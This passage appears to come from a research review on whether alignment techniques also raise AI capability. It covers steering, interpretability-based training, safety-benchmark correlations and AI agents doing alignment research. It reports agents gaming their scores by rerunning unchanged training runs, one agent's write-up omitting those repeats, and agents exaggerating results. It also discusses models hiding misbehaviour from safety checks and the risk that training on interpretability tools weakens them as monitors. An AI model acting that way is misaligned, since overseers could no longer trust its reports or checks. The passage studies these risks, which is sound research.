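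| Method | Accuracy on new facts (%) | Effect on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6 | – |
| Ordinary training | 93 | – |
| Steering during training | 79 | Preserved |
| Steering the finished model | 37 | Substantially worse |

Steering during training was clearly the better of the two, but it still lowered the score by 14 points on the task the model was being trained for. MMLU scores did not reflect this loss, because MMLU tests what the model already knew. In further experiments on harmless medical data, preventative steering reduced sycophancy and hallucination almost to zero, again with a negligible effect on MMLU.

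Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found less favourable results in an independent audit, *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They applied the method to three open models with 7 billion to 14 billion weights, training each on data that encouraged sycophancy or hallucination and testing 13 steering strengths from zero upwards. MMLU scores again held fairly steady, varying by at most 2.1 points across these strengths for any one model and trait.

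Steering suppressed the traits only partly. At the highest strength, the models still scored 70% to 95% of the maximum for hallucination. Tang and colleagues steered one layer of each model, whereas Chen and Arditi steered all layers, which may explain the difference in results.

More surprisingly, steering also changed how often the models refused harmful requests. Steering against hallucination reduced the success rate of harmful requests on a test called HarmBench from 61% to 22% in the Llama model, and from 91% to 6% in the largest Qwen model. Some of this drop may be a return to normal, because training on the hallucination data had weakened the models' refusals. Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. The largest Qwen model's rate of compliance with unsafe prompts on another test, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single training run,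 so the smaller changes could be chance. Even so, a steady MMLU score is poor evidence that a steering method leaves a model's other behavior, including its safety, unchanged.

### The same tools for better reasoning

Other researchers have used these tools purely to raise capability. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEPO*, used a sparse autoencoder to improve reinforcement learning on maths and programming. GRPO gives every token in a solution the same value, including tokens that contributed nothing. SAEPO adds a separate score for each token:

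A_t = A + αS_t

A is GRPO's value for the whole solution. S_t is high if the features active at token t resemble those in other correct solutions more than those in incorrect ones. If A is 1.73, α is 0.1 and S_t is 2, the token's value is 1.93.

When used with GRPO, SAEPO raised the average score on six maths tests from 35.6 to 38.7 for a model with 1.7 billion weights, from 48.4 to 50.0 for one with 4 billion, and from 35.3 to 41.9 for one with 7 billion. It also scored higher on average than three other methods that give tokens separate credit. Zhao and colleagues then introduced errors into individual steps, such as changing "8 × 3 = 24" to "8 × 3 = 25", and the scores of the altered tokens fell on average.

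The gain may not have required an interpretability tool. When Zhao and colleagues compared raw activations instead of autoencoder features, the smallest model averaged 36.5. It scored about 2 points higher with the autoencoder, but almost all of that difference came from eight problems on the two shortest tests. On the other four tests, it averaged 48.5 with the autoencoder, 48.2 with raw activations and 45.9 with plain GRPO. Using the model's internals seems to have helped, but splitting them into labelled features added little.

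Attention patterns can serve the same purpose. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (2025) identified "anchor" tokens, which later tokens attend to heavily. It also identified the tokens just before anchors, where the model tends to draw on text from further back. Replacing an anchor often changed the rest of the solution, while replacing other tokens mostly changed the wording. The researchers then multiplied the credit for important tokens by up to 1.5 during reinforcement learning. A model with 8 billion weights trained this way averaged 43.2 on five maths tests, compared with 39.4 when trained with plain GRPO.

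The experiment's controls show that the gain came from the choice of tokens. Giving extra credit to random tokens produced an average of 39.6, almost the same as plain GRPO, and giving it to the lowest-ranked tokens produced 32.5. The method adds only one pass through the model for each finished solution, compared with the thousands needed to write it.

Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Resa*, used a sparse autoencoder to avoid reinforcement learning. They trained the autoencoder on a small reasoning model's activations as it processed maths questions and answers. They then froze it, inserted it into the model, trained a small set of additional weights to keep the model's output the same with the autoencoder in place, and removed the autoencoder. This cost about $1 and raised the model's average score on six tests from 41.2 to 48.1, close to the 48.2 of a version trained with reinforcement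 learning. Plain fine-tuning on the same questions and answers cost about the same and gave an average of 39.0.

However, the features did not explain the gain. Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure at 26 layers and counted the "reasoning features" in each, meaning features that responded only to the markers around a model's reasoning. The layer that gave the highest average score, 49.4, had none, while the layer with the most gave 47.7. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) raises the related doubt that features that appear to represent reasoning may only reflect the words people use when they reason.

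Steering vectors have produced similar results. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which training a single steering vector matched the reasoning performance of full reinforcement learning. Such a small change could be enough if the base model already has the ability. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu et al., 2026) concludes from a range of studies that base models already contain directions for behaviours such as backtracking, and that reinforcement learning mainly teaches them when to use these behaviours. This fits Cai and colleagues' finding that a rank-one change to the weights recovers most of the benefit of reinforcement learning.

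### How the safety and capability experiments compare

The two groups of experiments use largely the same tools. Zhang and colleagues organise their survey around this overlap, listing one set of methods for locating and steering parts of a model and then describing how researchers apply them to alignment, capability and efficiency. The experiments differ mainly in their labels and in what the researchers chose to measure.

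| Experiment | Use of the model's internals | Plain baseline | Result | Extra cost of using internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | Probes reward corrections | Same monitoring, no training: about 31% fewer hallucinations | 58% fewer | Labels, probes, training and 32 candidates per claim |
| Chen and Arditi | Steering vector added in training | Ordinary training: 93% on new facts, more hallucination | 79% on new facts, no extra hallucination | Extracting the vector |
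| Zhao and colleagues | Autoencoder features set credit | GRPO: 35.6 on maths | 38.7 | An autoencoder and comparisons between solutions |
| *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* | Attention patterns set credit | GRPO: 39.4 on maths | 43.2 | One pass per solution |
| Wang and colleagues | Autoencoder guides fine-tuning | Fine-tuning: 39.0 on reasoning | 48.1 | Little, at about $1 in total |

Two of the capability experiments beat a plain baseline with similar training resources. But Wang and colleagues' baseline was weak, because fine-tuning on bare answers made the model worse than before. The attention study is stronger evidence because it included a random control. The gains might not carry over to frontier systems, because all the models in these experiments had 12 billion weights or fewer and frontier developers already use more elaborate training methods.

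The safety benefits in these experiments came with small losses of capability. Goodfire's model did slightly worse on general knowledge, and Chen and Arditi's did slightly worse on new facts. On these measures, the experiments showed a positive alignment tax and no spillover. But a model that invents fewer facts is also a better product, and the probes that made it cheaper to reward accurate corrections could do the same for other skills that are hard to check. Probes and steering vectors are therefore not separable in content, however the models trained with them so far have scored.

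### The dispute over training on interpretability

Goodfire's plans caused an argument among AI safety researchers in 2026. Critics say that training a model on an interpretability tool can make the tool less reliable as an independent check on that model. Some also suspect that Goodfire will sell its methods to frontier developers, since they cannot see how else it would earn enough to satisfy its investors.

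Goodfire accepts that there is a tension and suggests using one set of tools for training and another for testing. Tools used in training have to be fast, whereas a developer can examine a finished model slowly and thoroughly. The company concedes that the two sets might share assumptions, which would make them less independent. It also says that all such solutions are hypothetical and would need extensive testing before use in a frontier training run.

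Its hallucination experiment provides some encouraging early evidence. After training, the reward probes chose corrections about equally well from the trained model's activations and from the original's. But the experiment tested one behaviour in one model after 360 training steps, and Prasad and colleagues say that further training might change the result.

The essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends this research but does not claim that developers should already train on internals. It argues that internals may make some goals much easier to specify, such as behaving well for the right reasons and not only because someone is watching. It also argues that all training puts pressure on an imperfect measure of what developers want, so there is no reason in principle to allow this for behaviour and forbid it for internals. Whether training on internals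 is safe depends on facts that nobody has established, including how much training on one interpretability tool affects the others.

The author also doubts that the check is worth much yet. The author trusts no existing lie detector, and Anthropic has only recently begun to mention interpretability in the reports it releases with its models. If the tools never become good enough to verify a model, a developer loses little by training on them.

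The essay's other reason for reassurance is that frontier developers use complex training software in which using internals would be very awkward, so they would do it only for a large gain. Commenters disputed this. One estimated that adding a probe to the reward would take a few days at most. Another said that the reward models used in RLHF are often little more than probes on a model's last layer, so developers have been doing something similar for years. The author agreed that this version would be easier, but still expected developers to resist the added complexity.

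One critic also argued that companies will adopt any useful method unless someone has already shown that it damages their safety tools, and cited companies' past training on models' written reasoning. The author replied that outsiders could run such tests fairly easily and that finding out how dangerous these methods are should be a high priority. This is a good reason to do the research in public, but public research helps only if the tests come before the methods spread.

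For separation, the dispute means that a developer may have to choose between using a tool to train models and reserving it to verify them. Neither an alignment tax nor a capability score measures this trade-off. Suppose 10% of a developer's models would have a serious hidden fault, and a tool finds 80% of the faults before release. Then 2% of the models are released with an unnoticed fault. If training on the tool halves the number of faulty models but the tool then finds only half of the remaining faults, the figure rises to 2.5%. Training would lower this figure below 2% only if the tool, or a replacement, still found more than 60% of the faults.

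This drawback may apply mainly to safety uses. The essay speculates that training on internals purely for capability, such as writing tidier code, would damage safety checks much less than training a model not to deceive. If so, capability developers could use these tools fairly freely, while safety researchers would have to weigh each use against the loss of a check they might need later.

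## Comparisons across many models, papers and researchers

Before-and-after experiments cover one technique and a few models at a time, so comparisons across many models are needed to show whether safety and capability usually rise together. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared dozens of language models and found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they examined rose strongly with general capability. They use the word "safetywashing" for presenting a capability gain as progress on safety. Two of their co-authors, Hendrycks and Mazeika, had recommended in 2022 that researchers measure capability alongside safety.

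Ren and colleagues worried that making a model stronger also raises its safety scores. Spillover is the reverse, where work on safety makes a model stronger, and a correlation between capability and safety scores cannot distinguish the two. The models also differed in size, architecture, data and later training, so this is evidence about optimisation in the wide sense and cannot isolate the effect of the optimiser.

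### How the study measured capability

Ren and colleagues tested 26 open chat models and 27 base models, which have had only pretraining, on 12 capability tests covering areas such as general knowledge, medicine, mathematics and common sense. They rescaled the scores on each test to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that varied most across models. This sum, the capabilities score, accounted for 70.8% of the variation in test scores among chat models and 78.3% among base models.

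They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety test, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation. For n models without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If the two orders match, ρ is 1, and if one is the reverse of the other, ρ is −1.

The table shows the scores of five invented models on two capability tests and three safety tests. Higher safety scores are better. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals.

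| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Capabilities score | Truthfulness | Resistance to jailbreaks | Resistance to sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | −2.0 | 30 | 80 | 90 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 0.0 | 55 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 20 | −0.5 | 40 | 70 | 80 |
| D | 70 | 30 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| E | 80 | 50 | 2.0 | 70 | 90 | 40 |

Model A is 1.41 standard deviations below average on both capability tests. Because there are only two tests and their scores rise together, the main component weights them equally. The capabilities score is therefore the sum of the two rescaled scores divided by √2, which is −2 for A. This score accounts for 85% of the variation and ranks the models A, C, B, D, E from weakest to strongest.

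Ranking the models by truthfulness gives the same order, except that B and D swap places. Each has a rank difference of 1, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. For resistance to jailbreaks, Σd² is 20 and ρ is 0. For resistance to sycophancy, ρ is −0.9, because the stronger models tend to be more sycophantic.

### Which safety scores rose with capability

Ren and colleagues counted a correlation below 0.4 as low. Their capability tests correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, so a safety test that correlates with them about as strongly behaves much like another capability test. The table gives some of their results, with every score arranged so that higher means safer.

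| Test | What it measures | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, used in research on supervising stronger models | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | −0.32 | 0.29 |
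| Calibration error on MMLU | Matching confidence to accuracy | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests | −0.79 | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking in text games | −0.48 | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.66 | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.91 | −0.89 |

Training compute predicted many of these scores about as well as capability did. For the chat models with known or estimated compute, the correlation between compute and QuALITY score was 0.92. A developer could therefore raise such a score just by training a larger model for longer.

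WMDP's negative correlation is almost inevitable, because a model's score falls when it correctly answers difficult science and cybersecurity questions. The sycophancy result is more informative, because base models show the same decline as chat models. Human-feedback training therefore cannot be the whole reason that stronger models were more sycophantic.

In the jailbreak results, more capable base models were much more likely to comply with harmful requests. This tendency was far weaker among chat models, most of which came from the same families, which suggests that later training can weaken the link with capability. The correlation between a safety score and capability therefore seems to depend on how the models were trained as well as on the test.

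It also depends on how researchers score the test. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, averages the squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and what turns out to be true. For a model that always reports the same confidence, one version of it is

(confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

A lower Brier score is better. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.24, while one that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the difference comes entirely from accuracy. On MMLU, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 0.96 for chat models. Calibration error omits the term that produces this difference, and its correlation with accuracy was only 0.20.

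Developers sometimes choose the wrong version of a test. BBQ, a test of social bias, has ambiguous questions that invite stereotyped answers and clear questions that its designers included as a comprehension check. Performance on the clear questions correlated with capability at 0.77, but Ren and colleagues point out that Google reported it as a safety result for its Gemma models.

The boundary between high and low correlations is uncertain. With 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 0.4 would be compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.7. Eight of the chat models are different sizes of Qwen1.5, so the models are not independent, which adds to the uncertainty. This uncertainty is far too small to change how the strongest results, such as those for QuALITY and WMDP, are classified, but it could change the classification of several results near 0.4.

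### Correlation and cause

One commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, an online summary by the same authors, objected that the correlations reflect how AI has developed so far rather than anything about the tests. More capable models tend to come out later, when developers have more safety research to draw on, so safety work could explain part of the correlation. If developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their strongest models, WMDP's correlation could turn positive. Someone could also lower a test's correlation by choosing models that had received unusual amounts of safety training.

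If a technique raises the truthfulness of all five invented models by 10 points, their order and the correlation of 0.9 stay the same. If only model A's developer uses a technique, and A's truthfulness rises from 30 to 75, the correlation falls to −0.1. The capability scores are the same in both cases. A correlation therefore cannot show how well a safety technique works, or whether it makes a model more capable.

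One author agreed that the correlations do not establish causation and might not hold for stronger models or new safety techniques, but defended them as a practical first step in finding out which safety problems will remain as models grow. An earlier draft put more emphasis on comparing models trained with the same mix of techniques, and the author still thought the method made most sense within such a group. The summary mentions that TruthfulQA seemed less correlated with scale in weaker models, and predicts that the same will happen with sycophancy.

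Another commenter asked why the study relied on correlation when the size of the improvement also matters. If the strongest model beats the weakest by one point and the models in between are in order, the correlation is 1, even though the gain is too small to advertise as a great advance. An author agreed that the spread of scores across models would have been a more natural way to describe this. MACHIAVELLI scores, for example, varied little between models.

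Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to focus on problems that capability gains won't solve. This is sensible advice about where extra work is needed, but a high correlation between a safety property and capability is not always a bad sign. The summary describes the ideal as finding training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. If every developer adopted a technique that made stronger models more honest, honesty would begin to correlate with capability because alignment research had succeeded.

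A method can also be valuable when scores on its benchmark improve with scale, provided researchers test it on a fixed model. Prasad and colleagues' work on hallucinations compared Gemma with a retrained version. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep using such controls. Early researchers on image classifiers' resistance to blurred or distorted pictures controlled for general accuracy, but later papers gradually returned to measures that rise with it. This history is a good reason to distrust safety scores in the announcement of a larger model, but a weaker reason to distrust a controlled experiment.

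The paper's broadest conclusion is that abstract arguments from alignment theory are a poor guide to research. The correlations do not test this directly, because although the paper gives arguments for and against several fields, nobody used those arguments to predict the correlations in advance. But the split between jailbreaks and older adversarial tests does show that similar arguments can apply to tests that behave very differently.

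### Newer models

The strongest open chat models Ren and colleagues tested were Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B, which newer models have long since surpassed. Studies of newer models have been narrower. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how readily models acting as agents turn to dangerous tools. Its safety score correlated at only about 0.10 with a model's rating on LMArena, where users choose the better of two anonymous models' answers. Claude 4 Sonnet was safer than most models with higher ratings.

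*PropensityBench* uses LMArena ratings to measure capability, while Ren and colleagues used ratings from the same website, then called Chatbot Arena, as an alignment test and found a correlation of 0.62 with capability. Both uses are defensible because user votes reflect both helpfulness and skill, but the results are hard to compare directly because the two studies measure different relationships.

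*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audited four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. It measured capability with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. Across seven models, scores on two of the safety benchmarks, R-Judge and AgentHarm, had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off. Across 18 models the correlation was 0.02, which shows that a trade-off found in a small sample can disappear when researchers add more models.

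After adjusting for knowledge, the audit found no remaining association between any of three safety scores and success on τ²-bench, a test of agent tasks, but with so few models it could have missed a modest one. The three safety benchmarks also ranked the same 18 models differently, so a developer could reach different conclusions about safety and capability by choosing a different one. R-Judge had a more basic problem, because a judge that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690 on its main measure. That is higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five could tell safe cases from unsafe ones to some extent.

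A model's safety score can also reflect its developer's filters. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 perfect safety scores of 1.00 because their companies' filters blocked the prompts before they reached the models. Models scored on their own behaviour ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Including the two filtered systems in a correlation between capability and safety could make capable models look safer when their developers had only run stricter filters.

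### Counting the uses of interpretability

Safety and capability can also be compared through papers. The April 2026 version of the interpretability survey by Zhang and colleagues groups about 233 entries by purpose, though a few seem to be the same paper listed under two headings.

| Purpose | Groups within it | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Safety and reliability 35, fairness and bias 15, persona and role 19 | 69 | 30% |
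| Capability | Multilingual ability 21, knowledge 41, reasoning 37 | 99 | 42% |
| Efficiency | Training 27, running finished models 38 | 65 | 28% |

About 70% of the entries are therefore uses for capability or efficiency, and only 15% concern safety and reliability specifically. This is good evidence that researchers apply interpretability tools widely outside alignment. It does not show that 70% of the field's effect is on capability, because the count gives a small improvement to a multilingual model the same weight as a reliable lie detector. The count also covers only published work that turned up in searches for keywords such as "neuron" and "circuit".

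The shares depend heavily on how entries are labelled. Zhang and colleagues put the study of induction heads by Olsson and colleagues under efficient training, although Olsson and colleagues gave safety as their motive. They also classify ROME and MEMIT, two well-known methods for editing facts inside a model, as improvements to capability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same two methods as safety applications, with the example of removing a hidden trigger that makes a model reveal a password. Moving all 41 entries on knowledge to alignment would raise alignment's share from 30% to 47% and lower capability's from 42% to 25%.

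Many of the entries also did not improve any model. Of the 27 on efficient training, 16 analyse or monitor a model without intervening in it. Some of these study how particular abilities form during training. Such studies might help developers later, but they did not themselves make training more efficient. By contrast, all 35 entries on safety and reliability involve an intervention.

An intervention does not necessarily make a deployed system safer. Barez and colleagues review whether understanding models makes them safer and call the common assumption that it does "largely untested". They describe some encouraging results, such as the use of activations to detect deliberately planted deceptive behaviour that ordinary behavioural tests can miss. But steering vectors often work less well on inputs unlike those used to create them, and one study found that current interpretability tools gave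 no clear benefit to AI agents that investigate other models.

Barez and colleagues sort the risks of interpretability into four classes: false confidence, failure after deployment, help for attackers and resources taken from other safety work. Faster capability progress is not one of them. They use "dual-use" mainly for knowledge that can help people either defend or attack a model, such as a published account of how it refuses dangerous requests. The review therefore adds more evidence about interpretability's benefit to safety than about its spillover into capabilities. Barez and colleagues raise doubts similar to those Potts expressed in 2025, so the large number of safety papers is not enough to show that interpretability helps safety more than capabilities.

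### Citations and researchers' opinions

Citations are more direct evidence of influence than subject labels are. They helped connect both H3 and the Outlier-Safe recipe to interpretability research. But people noticed these two cases because they showed influence, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how often alignment papers contribute to stronger models.

Estimating that rate would require a random sample of alignment papers. Someone would then have to read the capability papers that cite them and separate those that used a finding from those that only mentioned it. The study would also need a comparison group of similar papers with no safety motive. If 5% of the papers in each group led to a better training method, then alignment research would be no more likely than other research to cause capability gains. Even a careful study would miss unpublished uses inside companies and ideas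 that spread through conversation or when researchers change jobs.

Alignment researchers could also report what effects they think their own work has. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes a survey of about 125 alignment researchers by the company AE Studio. Respondents generally did not regard alignment and capability research as mutually exclusive. They were good at predicting which research directions their colleagues would find promising, and they did not think the field was on track to solve alignment.

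A researcher who rejects mutual exclusivity could still believe that the spillover is small, with alignment work adding almost nothing to capability, or that it adds as much as capability research does. In the simple model of the net effect, these beliefs correspond to s near 0 and s near 1, which have very different consequences. The respondents accurately predicted what their colleagues believed, but this doesn't show that those beliefs were correct.

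For a yes-or-no question, a random sample of 125 people would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. People who choose to answer a survey may also differ from those who don't. A survey would measure s better by asking researchers to compare a recent project's contribution to capability with what a capability researcher would have achieved in the same time. Alignment researchers have a reason to give low answers and may not know who has used their work, so it would help to ask capability researchers which alignment findings they have used.

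## Tests of AI agents that do alignment research

An AI agent that can choose a training method, run the experiment and interpret the results can use those skills for either alignment or capability research. In 2026, such agents reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models. In another test, an agent ran general AI experiments more efficiently than human experts. But agents did poorly at inventing new methods and judging research proposals, in both capability and alignment research. Most of this evidence concerns optimisation in the wide sense, because the agents mainly changed training data and objectives.

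### Agents that correct measured failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built teams of five agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and gave each team one alignment failure to correct. Four other agents first surveyed the literature. Each team member then worked in a loop for up to 48 hours. In each round, it read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent shared the result with its team.

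The ten failures were sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document), power-seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) and concealing uncertainty. The target models were open and had roughly 2 billion to 7 billion weights. Chen and colleagues measured each failure with three to five public benchmarks, and scored a method on each benchmark by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

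share = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

If a model improves from 0.4 to 0.7 and a perfect score is 1, it has achieved a 0.5 share of the possible improvement. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks. Shares of 0.5 and 0.08 have a geometric mean of 0.2, and a single share of 0 makes the mean 0, so a method had to work on every benchmark.

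The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each one, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the methods Chen and colleagues selected still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best dataset had about 2,400 examples, and the model trained on it scored 65% on a simulated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

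Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, and gave each researcher up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. It is better evidence for the value of many cheap attempts than for the quality of the agents' ideas. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

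### Which parts are specific to alignment

Only these agents' benchmarks, instructions and literature survey were specific to alignment. The leaderboard, code checks and training loop would work for any goal that can be scored.

Even the capability check could be used to improve capabilities. Chen and colleagues tested general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following, and rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests was entirely below the original model's. A capability developer could tell the agents to maximise those three scores, and either use the safety benchmarks as the check or leave safety out. The code is public, so the system is not separable in content or in use.

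The check also cannot measure spillover, because it rejects methods that clearly reduce capability but passes those that raise it. The experiment therefore shows that agents can improve alignment without much damage to three general skills, but not whether the same training made the models more capable.

Developers already use agents in similar ways to improve capabilities. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes one model post-training another from a fairly vague prompt. Agents have also worked on the optimiser in the narrow sense. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes Andrej Karpathy's "autoresearch" experiment, in which the successful changes included adjusting AdamW's constants and even changing the random seed. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents compete to train a small language model in fewer steps. Some agents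 did far better than others, but the components of the winning entries all resembled published methods.

### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured skill at choosing experiments separately from programming skill. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent wrote and ran the code. At least one of the eight tasks, making a model resist adversarial prompts, was alignment work. Others included selecting pretraining data and training language models. Each attempt had 40 hours of GPU time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best expert attempt at each task as the baseline.

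They measured skill as a saving in computation:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needs / GPU hours the model needs

Both figures are for reaching the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores, ignoring computation, have doubled only every 14.6 months.

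Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions had no new components either, and 72% of them combined published methods. The tasks may not have required invention.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave two models 3,000 GPU hours each to invent a better way of training a model after pretraining (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their results with those of a recent human method, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% if its slower training didn't count against it. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Newer models that already knew of the human method still could not fully match it, so carrying out the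 idea was difficult too.

Chen and colleagues' success is compatible with these results because their agents mostly adapted known methods. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one established approach. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel, the winning method did much better than the usual winner in audits of power-seeking but worse in audits of sycophancy. They did not ask the agents to match an unseen human invention, so their results cannot show whether agents are better at inventing methods for alignment than for capability.

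Agents also cheated in similar ways in both kinds of research. Both of Epoch's models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a lucky score, and Sol's write-up did not mention the repeats. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of those 39 involved rerunning an unchanged method.

### Judging research proposals

Researchers must also decide which projects are worth starting, often without a score to go by. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers rated them on a five-point scale, discussed their disagreements with a partner and revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the ratings differed by at least two points. Claude Fable 5 picked the higher-rated proposal in 60%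 of these pairs. Baig and colleagues estimated that another researcher would do so in 77%.

With 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5's result is weak evidence that it can judge safety proposals better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. This suggests that a model can do well at general agent tasks and still judge safety proposals poorly, though the test is too small to rank the models.

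The human ratings are also uncertain. Before discussion, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that the raters had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 agreed with the ratings on 69% of 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals addressed the same question, models gave too much weight to how closely each one answered it.

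AI agents also show poor research judgement outside alignment. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the work of human researchers in four fields, including code generation and machine learning systems. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals closest to human papers on presentation and furthest behind on expected success. AI ideas that appeared in no human paper did worst, so the agents were not finding good directions that people had overlooked. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), a test of general machine learning proposals, the open model Llama-3.3-70B recognised every sound proposal but only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a stricter prompt, it recognised 55.6% of the unsound proposals but only 74.4% of the sound ones.

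Agents have similar trouble when they carry out a whole project. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The original authors rejected both results. The agents proposed some impressive directions but quickly dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data.

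### Whether easy measurement favours capability

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest that AI may speed up safety research less than capability research because safety is harder to measure. For instance, a model that learns to hide its misbehaviour could get a better safety score without becoming safer. They say there is little evidence about whether AI helps safety teams as much as other teams.

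A smaller experiment in *TasteVal* tests part of this argument. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function and the data for checking progress in four of their tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Agents therefore seem to lose at least half of their efficiency without a clear score. But with only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The human experts who set the baseline had the scores, and they might have lost as much efficiency without them.

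Agents can fail at a task even when their results are easy to score. Epoch's agents had clear measures of success and still failed to invent a good method. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Such code is fairly easy to test, so something other than ease of testing must explain the difference, such as the difficulty of the programming.

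Even if agents were equally good at scored work in both fields, they could speed up capability research more than alignment research. Suppose they do scored work four times as fast as people and cannot help with anything else. If 80% of capability research has a usable score, the field needs 0.2 + 0.8/4, or 0.4, of its original time, which makes it 2.5 times as fast. If only 40% of alignment research has a usable score, that field needs 0.6 + 0.4/4, or 0.7, of its original time, which makes it about 1.4 times as fast. These percentages are invented, but any difference in the same direction would favour capability. In the earlier speed-up model, alignment would be less advanced when capability reached any given level.

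Errors are also harder to catch in alignment work that isn't scored. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that even without deliberate sabotage, agents could produce convincing safety research with mistakes that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then wrongly believe they had aligned their next model. Epoch's agents also exaggerated their success, but the researchers could compare the claims with the training results.

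Chen and colleagues share part of this concern. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour to test, but some serious failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days. They warn that alignment might then improve more slowly than capability.

The little evidence from inside companies is inconclusive. The Russian technology site iXBT reports on OpenAI's survey of its researchers in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Safety researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind the company's latest models, while pretraining researchers said they had developed some ideas with its coding agent. That fits the claim that agents help capability more, but post-training also raises capability, and researchers there credited people with all the main ideas too.

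### What a fair comparison would require

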